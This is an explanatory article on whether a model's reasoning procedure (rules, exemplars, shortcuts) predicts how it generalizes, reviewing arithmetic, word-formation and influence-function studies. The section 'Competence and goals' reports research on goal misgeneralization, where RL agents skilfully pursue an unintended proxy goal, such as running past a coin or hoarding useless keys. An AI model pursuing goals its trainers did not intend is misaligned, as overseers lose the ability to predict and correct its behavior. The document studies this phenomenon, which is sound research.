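# Does the Kind of Reasoning a Model Uses Predict How Its Behavior Generalizes?

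## Reasoning, generalization and what would count as a prediction

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs match the desired ones, but engineers don't specify the steps the network uses to produce them. Two networks can therefore produce the same outputs in different ways, and the difference may become visible only when new inputs no longer resemble the training data. Researchers therefore ask whether knowing the procedure a model uses would let them predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations, and which goals or values it will act on there.

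*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, uses the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand about how they do it. Closing the gap would not automatically make models predictable. Models may well use different procedures, and changing a model's procedure may well change how it generalizes, but nobody can yet observe a procedure and predict from it how the model will generalize. These are separate claims, and it is easy to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

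### Four ways to add

Suppose a model is trained to add two whole numbers from 0 to 99. There are 10,000 such pairs, and the training data includes most of them but leaves out 47 + 38. Here are four procedures the model might learn.

Given 47 + 38, a table of stored sums looks up the answer. A nearest-example guesser finds the most similar pair it has seen and returns that pair's answer. A last-digit shortcut adds only the units: 7 and 8 make 15, so the answer ends in 5. This doesn't give the full sum, but it is enough to choose the correct option every time if the training exercises are multiple choice and no two options end in the same digit. Column addition writes down the 5, carries the 1, adds 4 + 3 + 1 to get 8, and answers 85.

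| Procedure | 47 + 37 (in training) | 47 + 38 (held out) | 347 + 238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored sums | 84 | no answer | no answer |
| Nearest-example guesser | 84 | 84 | 198 |
| Last-digit shortcut | ends in 4 | ends in 5 | ends in 5 |
| Column addition | 84 | 85 | 585 |

The guesser answers 198 because the closest pair in its memory is 99 + 99. The shortcut still picks the right option for 347 + 238 if only one option ends in 5, but it can't choose between 575 and 585. Column addition gets 585 only if it adds every column in the numbers. A version that always adds exactly two columns would answer 85.

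The held-out sum 47 + 38 is in-distribution (ID) because it is the same kind of input as the training data, although the model never saw it. Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs differ from the training data in a specified way, such as length, format or situation. For example, 347 + 238 is OOD in length.

Column addition is an instance of rule-based reasoning, which applies a procedure stated over variables, so the answer does not depend on which similar examples the model saw. The guesser's method is exemplar-based reasoning, which some papers call case-based and which answers by overall similarity to remembered examples. The table's method is lookup, which retrieves a stored answer for a particular input. Analogical reasoning carries a pattern of relations from a known case to a new one. For example, someone who remembers that 47 + 37 is 84, and notices that 38 is one more than 37, can conclude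 that 47 + 38 is one more than 84, or 85. Some linguists use "analogical" for exemplar-based reasoning, which can be confusing because copying the remembered answer in this example would give 84 instead.

A shortcut is a feature or procedure that gives right answers in training but is not what the task is about. A heuristic is a partial rule that is right for some inputs and narrows the answer for others. For example, a number in the forties plus a number in the thirties must lie between 70 and 88. Adding the units of 47 + 38 shows that the last digit is 5, which leaves only 75 and 85. Adding the units can therefore be a shortcut when it is enough to get right answers in training, and a heuristic when the model combines it with something else, such as the range.

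The categories also overlap at their edges. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* that a rule needs some lookup. Adding 42 and 57 by columns requires already knowing that 2 + 7 is 9 and that 4 + 5 is 9. They call these facts "unit rules", and count a model as rule-based if the set of unit rules it needs is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it. Column addition needs the 100 single-digit sums and a way to handle the carry, however long the numbers get. A lookup table of whole sums needs 10,000 entries for two-digit numbers and a million for three-digit ones. Each of those tables is finite too, so the criterion depends on what counts as a "reasonable size", and the difference between rule and lookup is one of degree.

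Researchers can look inside a network to find out which procedure it uses. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that produces a given behavior, such as working out the carry in a sum. Ablation means disabling a component to see what depends on it. If disabling the supposed carry circuit makes the network fail at 47 + 38, which needs a carry, but not at 42 + 57, which doesn't, that supports the guess. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information, such as whether a sum involves a carry, from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes an input). Both tools can mislead. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes probes that read a property accurately even though pushing the activations along the direction the probe reads doesn't reliably change the network's behavior. It also describes circuits that looked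 sound under ablation but proved unreliable when the inputs shifted.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. It is much easier to read than the model's activations, but it may not match the computation behind the answer. Developers can try to change how a model reaches its answers by training it further. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training on example responses, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes rewarded outputs more likely.

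### Why training leaves the procedure open

The nearest-example guesser becomes much harder to distinguish from column addition if it averages the answers of the nearest examples on either side. For 47 + 38, it averages 84 (from 47 + 37) and 86 (from 47 + 39) to get 85. Across almost the whole range, it agrees with column addition on both training and held-out sums, so neither the training data nor an ordinary test on similar data can show which of the two a network has learned.

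In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network on a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network could therefore separate them in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location. It did well on new images arranged the same way, but when the researchers moved the objects around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use location. Nothing in the training images favored shape, even though people would consider it the obvious rule.

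D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that models could diverge under stress tests when their training differed only in the random seed, the arbitrary number that sets the starting weights and other chance elements. The familiar explanation for failures in deployment was a conflict between the training data and the real task, such as a misleading cue that any accurate model would have to use. That doesn't explain the divergence, because such a conflict should make these models fail in the same way.

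When the training data leave the choice of solution open, both the network's architecture and the variety of the data can influence which solution it learns. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken the location shortcut, because it processes every part of an image in the same way. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyzes transformers, the network design behind current language models, on sequences where a shortcut based on position reaches 100% training accuracy but inevitably fails on the OOD test. It proves that with sufficiently diverse training data the transformer avoids the shortcut, even though the shortcut would still fit that data perfectly. Forecasts of how a network will generalize can therefore use features of the training set-up or the finished network, as well as accuracy.

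### From procedure to behavior

The case for forecasting from procedures runs like this:

1. Two models give the same answers on ID inputs.
2. They reach those answers by different procedures.
3. On certain OOD inputs, those procedures yield different answers.
4. Each model has one procedure.
5. Each model keeps its procedure on the new inputs.

So the two models will behave differently on those OOD inputs, and anyone who knows the procedures can predict how. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a common assumption of the same kind, that a model will succeed at a generalization task if and only if it has a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task.

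Different procedures can give the same answers, so whether they differ has to be checked case by case. Column addition and counting up one at a time agree on every sum, so knowing which one a model uses would not help predict whether its answers are correct. Once the procedures are known, one can usually check this with pencil and paper. The assumptions about the model itself are weaker.

Forecasting a model's behavior from its procedure relies on two assumptions. The first is that the model uses a single procedure. A network can hold several at once, such as stored answers for some sums and a calculation for others, and then the forecast depends on which one produces the answer on the new input. The second is that the model keeps its procedure when the inputs change. It may not, just as a person who meets an unfamiliar kind of problem may try something else.

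In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) show that a model does not always reason the same way on new inputs as on familiar ones. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of parentheses as true or false. In training, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nested them properly, and every false string failed both tests. A model could therefore reach perfect accuracy either by counting or by checking the nesting. Strings such as ")(", with equal counts and bad nesting, tell the two rules apart. Most models tended to follow one of the two rules on these strings, but 18 instead answered "true" if the string began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that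 the rule was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. Someone who had correctly worked out how these models handled the training strings would still have mispredicted how they handled the new ones.

One response is to check again on each new input. Huang and colleagues locate a mechanism on familiar inputs, then test whether it is still operating on an unfamiliar one before predicting that the model will answer correctly. This avoids assuming that the procedure stays the same, but it requires having the new input. The method could be used to flag a doubtful answer when the model is in use, but not to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has yet thought to write down.

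### A forecast that can fail

The claim that a model's reasoning procedure predicts its generalization is true by definition if the procedure is defined by how it generalizes. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on in-distribution tests and fail on out-of-distribution tests. This definition is useful for sorting failures after the fact, but saying that a model will fail out of distribution because it uses a shortcut only repeats the definition. The same problem arises with "rule-based" if the term only means "generalizes well".

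The definitions in Hu and colleagues come close to this. They explicitly use "case-based" to describe a behavior, in which the model's accuracy on some test examples falls when similar examples are missing from its training set. Reasoning is rule-based if the missing examples make little difference. It would therefore be circular to conclude from such a test that a rule-based model generalizes to sums with missing neighbors. Concluding that it will also add longer numbers is not circular, because length played no part in the classification, and the two-column version of column addition shows how that conclusion could be false.

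A forecast has to identify the model's procedure without using the out-of-distribution results it is meant to forecast. The evidence may come from circuits, written reasoning, or a different behavioral test. The forecast should also be specific. Almost any defect could make a model get 47 + 38 wrong, so a forecast that it will answer 84 is more useful, because that answer points to one procedure and, if it occurs, counts against the others. Finally, the forecast has to beat simple baselines. If nearly all models of a certain size can add three-digit numbers, then forecasting that one of them will succeed because it uses column addition adds nothing to a forecast based on its size.

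The last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Li and colleagues tried to forecast which of their models would follow the nesting rule, using only attention patterns (which record how strongly each part of the network draws on each symbol) from familiar strings. They scored each forecast by how often it ranked a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other one, so guessing would score 0.5. On random splits of the models, two forecasts from attention patterns scored 0.85 and 0.88, while a baseline that used only the models' depth, width and weight decay (a training setting that discourages large weights) scored 0.95. The attention forecasts beat the baseline, with 0.73 and 0.75 against 0.54, when the test models had a combination of depth and weight decay absent from the data used to fit the forecast.

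The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, proposes a contest that applies similar conditions to models that solve olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it and a kind of change to the problem, such as new numbers in the same template. They must predict whether the model will stay correct under that change. The test problems are unpublished, and entries run on the organizers' machines. In trials with one 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of its activations was right about 58% of the time and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty about 69%, against 50% for guessing. The margins of error were wide (7.5 and 10 points), so the classifier may not be better than the probe. Still, a method for detecting robust reasoning will have to do better than a measure of the model's confidence. Even a winning entry would predict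 only whether an answer is right, not which wrong answer the model gives.

### Competence and goals

All of this concerns getting answers right, but a model in a new situation can also competently pursue a goal its trainers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in RL agents, systems that learn to act by trial and reward. The paper distinguished capability failures, where the agent does nothing sensible, from goal misgeneralization, where the agent keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal.

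Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game where a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding hazards as skillfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training. This is the same problem as in the stars and moons example, with a goal in place of a visual category, and Langosco and colleagues attributed it to underspecification. A more recent theoretical paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), proves more generally that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralization.

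Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later collected them anywhere.

Inferring a goal from behavior also requires a baseline, since an agent may pick up a coin without seeking it. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent picked up the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin often lies on the way. The paper suggests that the small difference may reflect the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

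A misdirected agent and an incompetent one can both earn little reward. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first is that the agent was pursuing some reward function R. The probability of the trajectory is then p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), a sum over possible rewards, each weighted by its prior plausibility. The second is that a fixed policy d with no goal produced the moves, which gives p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d). They define goal misgeneralization as low reward in the new environment together with p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a policy that walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and a 0.07 probability for one that got stuck after a change of starting point. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes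 intractable in large environments.

One of their tests is directly relevant to predicting behavior from a model's internals. The CoinRun agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent reached it 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept moving right. Someone who assumed that the critic represented the agent's goals would have wrongly predicted that the agent would run to the wall and stay there.

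Other agents learned to pursue a means to the reward as if it were the goal. In one maze, an agent was rewarded for opening chests. Each chest used up a key, and keys were scarce in training. Given a maze with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. Language-model agents show a milder form of this. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), they always solved grid worlds that required a key to open a door, yet goal-like objects that served no purpose still influenced their behavior. The paper conjectures that the models learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

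It is hard to predict from general principles which of several possible goals an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, favoring color over shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents on colored shapes in mazes, some on one goal and some on two in succession, and found that they tended to favor shape over color. They then used only each agent's training history to predict which of two objects it would choose. Their model, which represents an agent's preferences with ten numbers, did better than guessing and better than a version that considered only the latest goal, because goals learned early persisted through later training. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it also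 predicted the preferences of agents with two. The study covers only a toy setting with one network design and one kind of task. But its predictions did not require examining the networks' internals, so they set a baseline that any prediction based on an agent's internal procedure would have to beat.

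## Removing training examples to tell rules from similarity

A researcher can remove 47 + 38 and all its neighbors from the training data and retrain the network. It should then fail on 47 + 38 if it guesses from the nearest example, but still answer 85 if it uses column addition. Comparing its answers after the two rounds of training gives evidence about its procedure without examining its internals.

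The researcher has to choose carefully which examples to remove, because many gaps in the training data affect both kinds of learner equally.

### Which gaps separate the learners

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapted a design from cognitive psychology. In the paper's illustration, a learner sees objects that vary in color and shape and learns invented names for them. Green objects are "daxes" and purple objects are "feps", whatever their shape. The learner never sees a green circle in training and has to name one afterwards. The set of training examples varies between conditions.

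| Condition | Training examples | Rule learner names the green circle | Exemplar learner names the green circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict condition, the examples fit both "green things are daxes" and "diamonds are daxes", so a rule learner could adopt either rule. For an exemplar learner, the green circle is equally similar to both examples, because it shares its color with the dax and its shape with the fep. The answer therefore shows only which feature the learner uses more easily. Dasgupta and colleagues expect people to say "fep", because people tend to name objects by shape.

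In the zero-shot condition, the training set contains no circles. A rule learner classifies by color, since both training objects are diamonds, and labels the green circle "dax". An exemplar learner gives the same answer, because the green circle shares its color with the green diamond and has nothing in common with the purple one.

Partial exposure adds a purple circle to the zero-shot examples. Diamonds have both names, so shape cannot be the rule, and a rule learner still calls the green circle "dax". But the exemplar learner is back to a tie, because the green circle resembles the green diamond in color and the purple circle in shape. The extra example fits the color rule, so it should harm only a learner that relies on overall similarity.

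Dasgupta and colleagues score this as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. A rule learner scores 0. An exemplar learner with no preference between the features scores about 0.5, because its accuracy drops from 100% to chance. They measure preference between the features separately, as accuracy in the cue-conflict condition minus 0.5.

The researchers first tested the score on models whose workings they knew. Logistic regression, which could only draw a straight boundary between the categories, scored zero. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to the training points, scored high. Small neural networks scored in between.

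They then trained a network to tell positive movie reviews from negative ones, using the presence of the word "film" in place of shape. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. When "film" appeared in half the training reviews of the opposite sentiment, accuracy fell to 30.1%. Similarity alone would produce a tie, and so 50% accuracy, so it can't be the whole explanation. "Film" was also easier for the network to learn than sentiment, as the 19.7% accuracy in the cue-conflict condition shows. To separate the two effects, the researchers compared several pairs of features in photographs of faces. Partial exposure still reduced accuracy after they accounted for one feature being easier to learn than the other.

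The face experiments also included a case where removing training data improved accuracy. Blond men are rare in the photographs. A network trained to recognize men without any examples of blond men classified them correctly about 60% of the time. Removing the blond women from its training data as well raised this to 75%.

### Examples in the weights and in the prompt

A language model can learn from examples during training, which stores information in its weights, and from examples in its prompt, which it uses without changing its weights. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of learning.

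The first experiments used small transformers and artificial stimuli, each made of two features that were equally easy to learn. When the partial-exposure examples were in the training data, the transformers followed the rule completely. When the examples were in the prompt, the transformers split their answers evenly between the two tied labels. The prompts also included a third label, so the researchers could tell this even split from random guessing. The researchers had first trained these transformers on tasks that either rules or similarity could solve, so this earlier training didn't favor similarity.

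The researchers then gave pretrained language models prompts that paired color and shape words with nonsense names. A model with 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights) behaved partly like a rule learner. One with 7 billion did so less, and one with 1 billion was effectively a pure exemplar learner. Enlarging the small transformers did not make them more rule-based, but training them on prompts that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains a lot of rule-like structure, and that only larger models learn it. This is a reasonable guess, although it rests on three model sizes.

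Chan and colleagues' results for learning in weights seem to conflict with those of Dasgupta and colleagues, whose networks also learned from training data but were exemplar-based. However, Dasgupta and colleagues tested older network designs on photographs and reviews, while Chan and colleagues tested transformers on clean artificial features. A result on this test therefore applies to a specific network, data and way of learning, and shouldn't be generalized to all neural networks, or even to the same network when the examples are in a prompt.

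### A hole in a grid of sums

Hu and colleagues applied the same idea to arithmetic with a method they call leave-square-out. For addition, they placed all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 on a grid and removed the square in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, which held 441 of the 10,000 pairs. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the remaining sums and tested it on the missing ones.

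They did the same for four other tasks:

- addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113
- addition in base 9
- the formula a + 2b + 3
- a word problem that gives the number of heads and legs on a farm and asks how many rabbits and chickens there are

As a control, the researchers also trained on a random 70% of each dataset, and GPT-2 got every test question right. In the leave-square-out test, it had over 95% of the data, but its accuracy showed a "hole". It did well near the edges of the missing square, where there were training examples close by, and failed toward the middle. The holes appeared wherever the researchers put the square, including in larger models such as Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5. They remained when the researchers used numbers up to 200 or 500, with a proportionally larger square.

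Hu and colleagues conclude that the models answer from nearby examples. The drop in accuracy alone would not establish this, because a network that had learned to add each column separately would also fail. With every sum of two numbers in the forties or fifties removed from training, the tens column never contains 4 + 4, 4 + 5 or 5 + 5. But such a network would fail on 41 + 41, near the corner of the missing square, just as it would on 50 + 50, near the center. GPT-2 did much better near the edges, which is better evidence that it relies on similarity than the drop in accuracy is.

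Removing a smaller square is less useful for telling rules from similarity. GPT-2 got everything right when the square was only 10 wide, and Hu and colleagues explain that every missing sum then had a close neighbor in training. But removing a square from 45 to 55 also leaves sums such as 44 + 44 in the data, so a model that adds column by column would still have all the single-digit sums it needs.

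The missing entries matter even more in a variant where the models wrote out the addition digit by digit before answering. The holes then became triangles. GPT-2 could now add 42 + 43, but not 47 + 48, which needs 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column, a step that no training example contained. Hu and colleagues take this as further evidence against rule-based reasoning, since the model could only repeat steps it had seen. But single-digit sums with a carry are the kind of "unit rules" that their definition lets a rule-based model look up. The triangles could therefore come from a model that follows the rule but lacks an entry the researchers deleted.

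A model that learns a rule can still fail on withheld examples if it never saw part of the rule. In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) wrote a simple baseline that adds column by column, using the single-column sums it collects from the training data. It got 100% on a random split of two-digit addition, but 0% when the split withheld every example of certain pairs of units digits.

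The same difficulty affects *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025), which withheld whole rules from the training data for a type of visual puzzle. One model solved about 93% of puzzles that used the rules it had trained on, and 47% of those that used a withheld rule. The study concludes that current approaches rely more on memorizing patterns than on abstract reasoning, but someone who reasons entirely by rules would also struggle with a rule they had never seen.

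### Giving the model the rule

Hu and colleagues also tried to change the procedure. In what they call rule-following fine-tuning, the prompt contains a short computer program for column addition. The model learns to quote the line of the program it is about to use, carry it out, and write down the new value of each variable. It trains on sums with 1 to 5 digits.

With this method, Llama-2-7B got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it had learned from worked examples without the program. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to reach over 95% accuracy on sums of up to 12 digits. This is good evidence that training a model to follow a written procedure can change how it generalizes. It is less clear which part of the method caused this, since the model had a program in its prompt and also wrote much longer answers.

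The models always chose the right step, and their remaining errors came from carrying it out badly. For instance, when told to remove the last digit from a list, a model would occasionally remove two. Someone who knew that a model was following the program would have correctly expected it to do well on longer sums, but to predict its accuracy, they would also have needed to know how often it made such mistakes.

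A follow-up, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (Hu, Kang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether following rules is a skill that carries over to new tasks. The researchers first trained models on 76 tasks with the rules written out. They then briefly trained the models on new tasks at lengths of 1 to 5 and tested them at lengths of 6 to 30. These models did better than models trained only on the new tasks.

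### Later tests with harder gaps

The addition experiments tested models from 2019 to 2023, so their results don't establish the limits of current models. In early 2025, Hu, Kang and colleagues reported that leading models still did badly on sums of more than 20 digits. By the end of that year, De Leeuw and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, described five-digit addition as a simple task for the best models. They also noted that the evidence is mixed on whether models add by generalizing or by using something like a lookup table.

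Not all networks leave a hole. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on modular addition and on the formula a + 2b + 3. A standard transformer with about a billion parameters fell to almost zero accuracy in the middle of the missing square, while a transformer with built-in sine and cosine functions showed no obvious hole. Dong and colleagues say the second transformer has a stronger tendency to learn rules. But repeating functions may simply be good at filling this kind of gap, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

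Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, designed a test that a model cannot pass by relying on similarity to its training examples. The task is to predict how a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of three cells (itself and its two neighbors) are 1, and 0 otherwise. Gray withheld the answer for one of the eight possible patterns of three cells.

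Suppose the missing pattern is 101, which gives 0. The three patterns most like it, 001, 111 and 100, all give 1. Whichever pattern is missing, the patterns most like it give the opposite answer, because changing any one cell changes the answer. A nearest-example method must therefore get the missing pattern wrong, and Gray proves the same for several other similarity methods.

Small transformers sometimes gave the right answer for the missing pattern, though they never saw it in training. They had to predict several steps ahead, and a wrong value for that pattern would spoil later predictions that did count in training. In the main experiment, 8 of 80 training runs recovered the missing answer. With longer training on the patterns that had failed at first, 47 of 60 runs succeeded. Gray confirmed that two fully successful models were computing the odd-or-even rule.

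So transformers can generalize by rules as well as by similarity. Which one a given transformer uses depends on the indirect evidence in its training data, how long it is trained, and chance.

### Rules and exemplars in word formation

Researchers can also build a rule learner and an exemplar learner from the same training data and see which one a language model resembles, instead of removing examples. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2024) did this for English nouns such as "availability" and "selfishness", using "analogical" to mean exemplar-based.

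They studied GPT-J, a language model whose training data are public. Adjectives ending in -able nearly always form nouns with -ity, and those ending in -ish with -ness, so a rule and a comparison with known words give the same answer. Adjectives ending in -ive and -ous are less regular, so they are more useful for telling rules from comparison.

Their rule learner forms rules such as "adjectives in -tive take -ity" and applies the most reliable one that fits. Their exemplar learner stores all the words and chooses the ending whose words are most similar overall to the new word. Hofmann and colleagues invented 50 adjectives of each kind, checked that none appeared in GPT-J's training data, and compared GPT-J's choices with those of the two learners.

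For the invented word "pepulative", the rule learner chose "pepulativity". The exemplar learner chose "pepulativeness" when it counted every occurrence of a word in the training data, because "manipulativeness" occurs there 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26. GPT-J also chose "pepulativeness".

On the regular adjectives, the two learners matched GPT-J equally well. On adjectives in -ous, the exemplar learner matched 70.3% of GPT-J's choices and the best rule learner matched 65.7%. On adjectives in -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that GPT-J relies on exemplars for new words therefore comes mainly from the -ous adjectives, where the exemplar learner still failed to match about 30% of its choices.

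Hofmann and colleagues' second argument uses words that were in GPT-J's training data. They argue that if GPT-J formed nouns by rule, it wouldn't need to store them, so it should be equally confident about common and rare ones. But it was more confident about the common ones, even for very regular endings such as -less. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores individual words. It doesn't show that GPT-J lacks a rule for new words, because a model could store common words and still apply a rule to new ones.

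This study comes closer to a real forecast than most work of its kind. The researchers fitted their learners to the training data, without using GPT-J's answers, and then used the learners to predict which ending GPT-J would give each new word. The rival predictions were specific enough that one set could be more accurate than the other.

### Tracing answers to documents

It is impractical to retrain a large language model every time someone wants to remove a few documents from its training data. One alternative is to invent tasks that the data are very unlikely to contain. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested models on the rules of made-up languages, then searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from its questions and answers. Only one of the strings appeared, in unrelated contexts. The paper acknowledges that this search makes recall unlikely but doesn't rule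 it out.

Another alternative is to estimate what removing a document would do. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions for this. The influence of a document x on an answer is

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, L(x, θ) is its error on the document, and H describes how the total training error curves around those weights. The product −H⁻¹∇L estimates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly more in training. Multiplying by ∇f gives the estimated change in f, the model's score for the answer.

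The researchers ranked 5 million documents by their influence on two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They asked factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points. They then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
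|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Documents tended to have a similar influence on different math questions of the same type. For questions about slopes, the most influential documents often contained the formula or a program for calculating a slope. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models were drawing on descriptions and examples of a procedure rather than retrieving stored answers.

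The 5 million documents were a small sample of the training data and may have missed rare documents that contained the answers. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely. They found documents in the sample with worked steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but those documents were not among the most influential. They also tested questions that looked similar but required no reasoning, and mostly did not find the shared influence.

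The study shows which documents mattered, but not how the model uses them. A model that had learned from a page about slopes might apply the formula or use an approximation that works for small numbers. Distinguishing between these would require another method, such as checking the model's answers to problems with much larger numbers, which was not the aim of the study.

### Exemplar models that look like rule learners

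All these tests depend on rule learners and exemplar learners behaving differently. The two can behave alike, as a recent dispute about how language models learn verbs illustrates.

Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, followed GPT-2 through its training to see whether it learned about classes of verbs before individual verbs. "Give" and "sell", for example, belong to one class, and "go" and "walk" to another. They found that differences between the classes emerged first, and concluded that abstraction drives the learning. A simple model that only counted words showed the opposite order.

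Houghton and Kapatsinski (2026), in *Exemplars in Disguise*, reproduced both orders with models that can't form abstractions at all. Their models estimate which words follow each verb using only that verb's own examples, and nothing they learn about "give" affects "sell". The estimated probability of a word after a given verb is

(count + k) / (n + kV)

where the count is how often the word has followed the verb, n is the number of examples of that verb so far, and V is the number of words in the vocabulary, here 1,000. The number k controls how cautious the model is. With k = 0.001, seeing a word once raises its probability from 0.001 to about 0.5. With k = 1, it rises only to about 0.002.

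When k was 0.1 or less, differences between individual verbs appeared first in at least 98% of runs. When k was 1, differences between classes appeared first in 70% of runs, and differences between individual verbs appeared first in 17%. Both kinds of model memorize in the same way and differ only in how strongly they react to each example.

The result comes from how Jian and Manning measured the learning of classes and of individual verbs. They counted classes as learned when enough verbs were reliably closer to their own class than to the other, even if the distances were small. They counted individual verbs as learned only when the average distance within a class exceeded a fixed threshold. A cautious learner keeps all the distances small, so it can pass the first test long before the second.

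This doesn't refute the partial-exposure experiments, because they look at a trained model's answers to a missing combination, not the order in which it learned. Dasgupta and colleagues also checked their score on known rule and exemplar models, but these checks show that the score does not identify the mechanism. The score fell when they made the Gaussian process treat more distant points as similar, although every version still predicted from similarity. It also rose when they added a term combining the two features to logistic regression, which stores no examples.

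This kind of test can show that a model's answers depend on certain training examples or combinations of features, but not that the model stores those examples and compares new inputs with them. There may not even be a sharp line between representing individual examples and representing what they have in common. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that when a network represents "give" across many weights, that representation already includes what the verb has in common with "sell".

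A model can also combine specific and general evidence. *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling* (Kapatsinski, 2026) studied whether GPT-2 does this when it estimates how likely a word is in a given context. Adaptive partial pooling means relying on that context when there are many examples of it, and on averages across other contexts when there are few. Houghton and Kapatsinski cite this work as evidence that transformers pool this way. It would be more useful to describe such a model by how much weight it gives each kind of evidence than to classify it as "rule or exemplar".

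### Beyond the withheld region

The improvement on blond men is not a successful forecast, because it came from the same comparison that defines the exemplar score. A better test would score many models on withheld examples, then check whether the scores predict the models' accuracy on a different kind of change, such as longer numbers.

The evidence on length is mixed. Hu and colleagues argue that a model that relies on nearby sums cannot be expected to add longer numbers, and Llama-2-7B's poor results without the written program fit this argument. But GPT-3.5, which also had a hole in the grid test, got 46.2% of 15-digit sums right when it gave the answer directly. There are far too many such sums for training to have included a close neighbor of each. Either GPT-3.5 used a different procedure for long sums, or the hole did not reliably indicate which procedure it used.

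Success on withheld examples can be just as misleading. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to write numbers from 0 to 999 in other bases, one digit at a time. The transformers were right 99.83% of the time on combinations of number and base withheld from training. Darade and Thorat warn that this doesn't prove the method would work without limit.

Shintani's experiments show that a model can be trained on all the facts it needs for longer sums and still fail at them. A tiny transformer trained on all two-digit sums, written in the form 49+07=056, got 92% of them right. Its training data contained every single-column sum, with and without a carry, which is all that adding longer numbers requires. But when Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, the model's accuracy fell to 0.08%.

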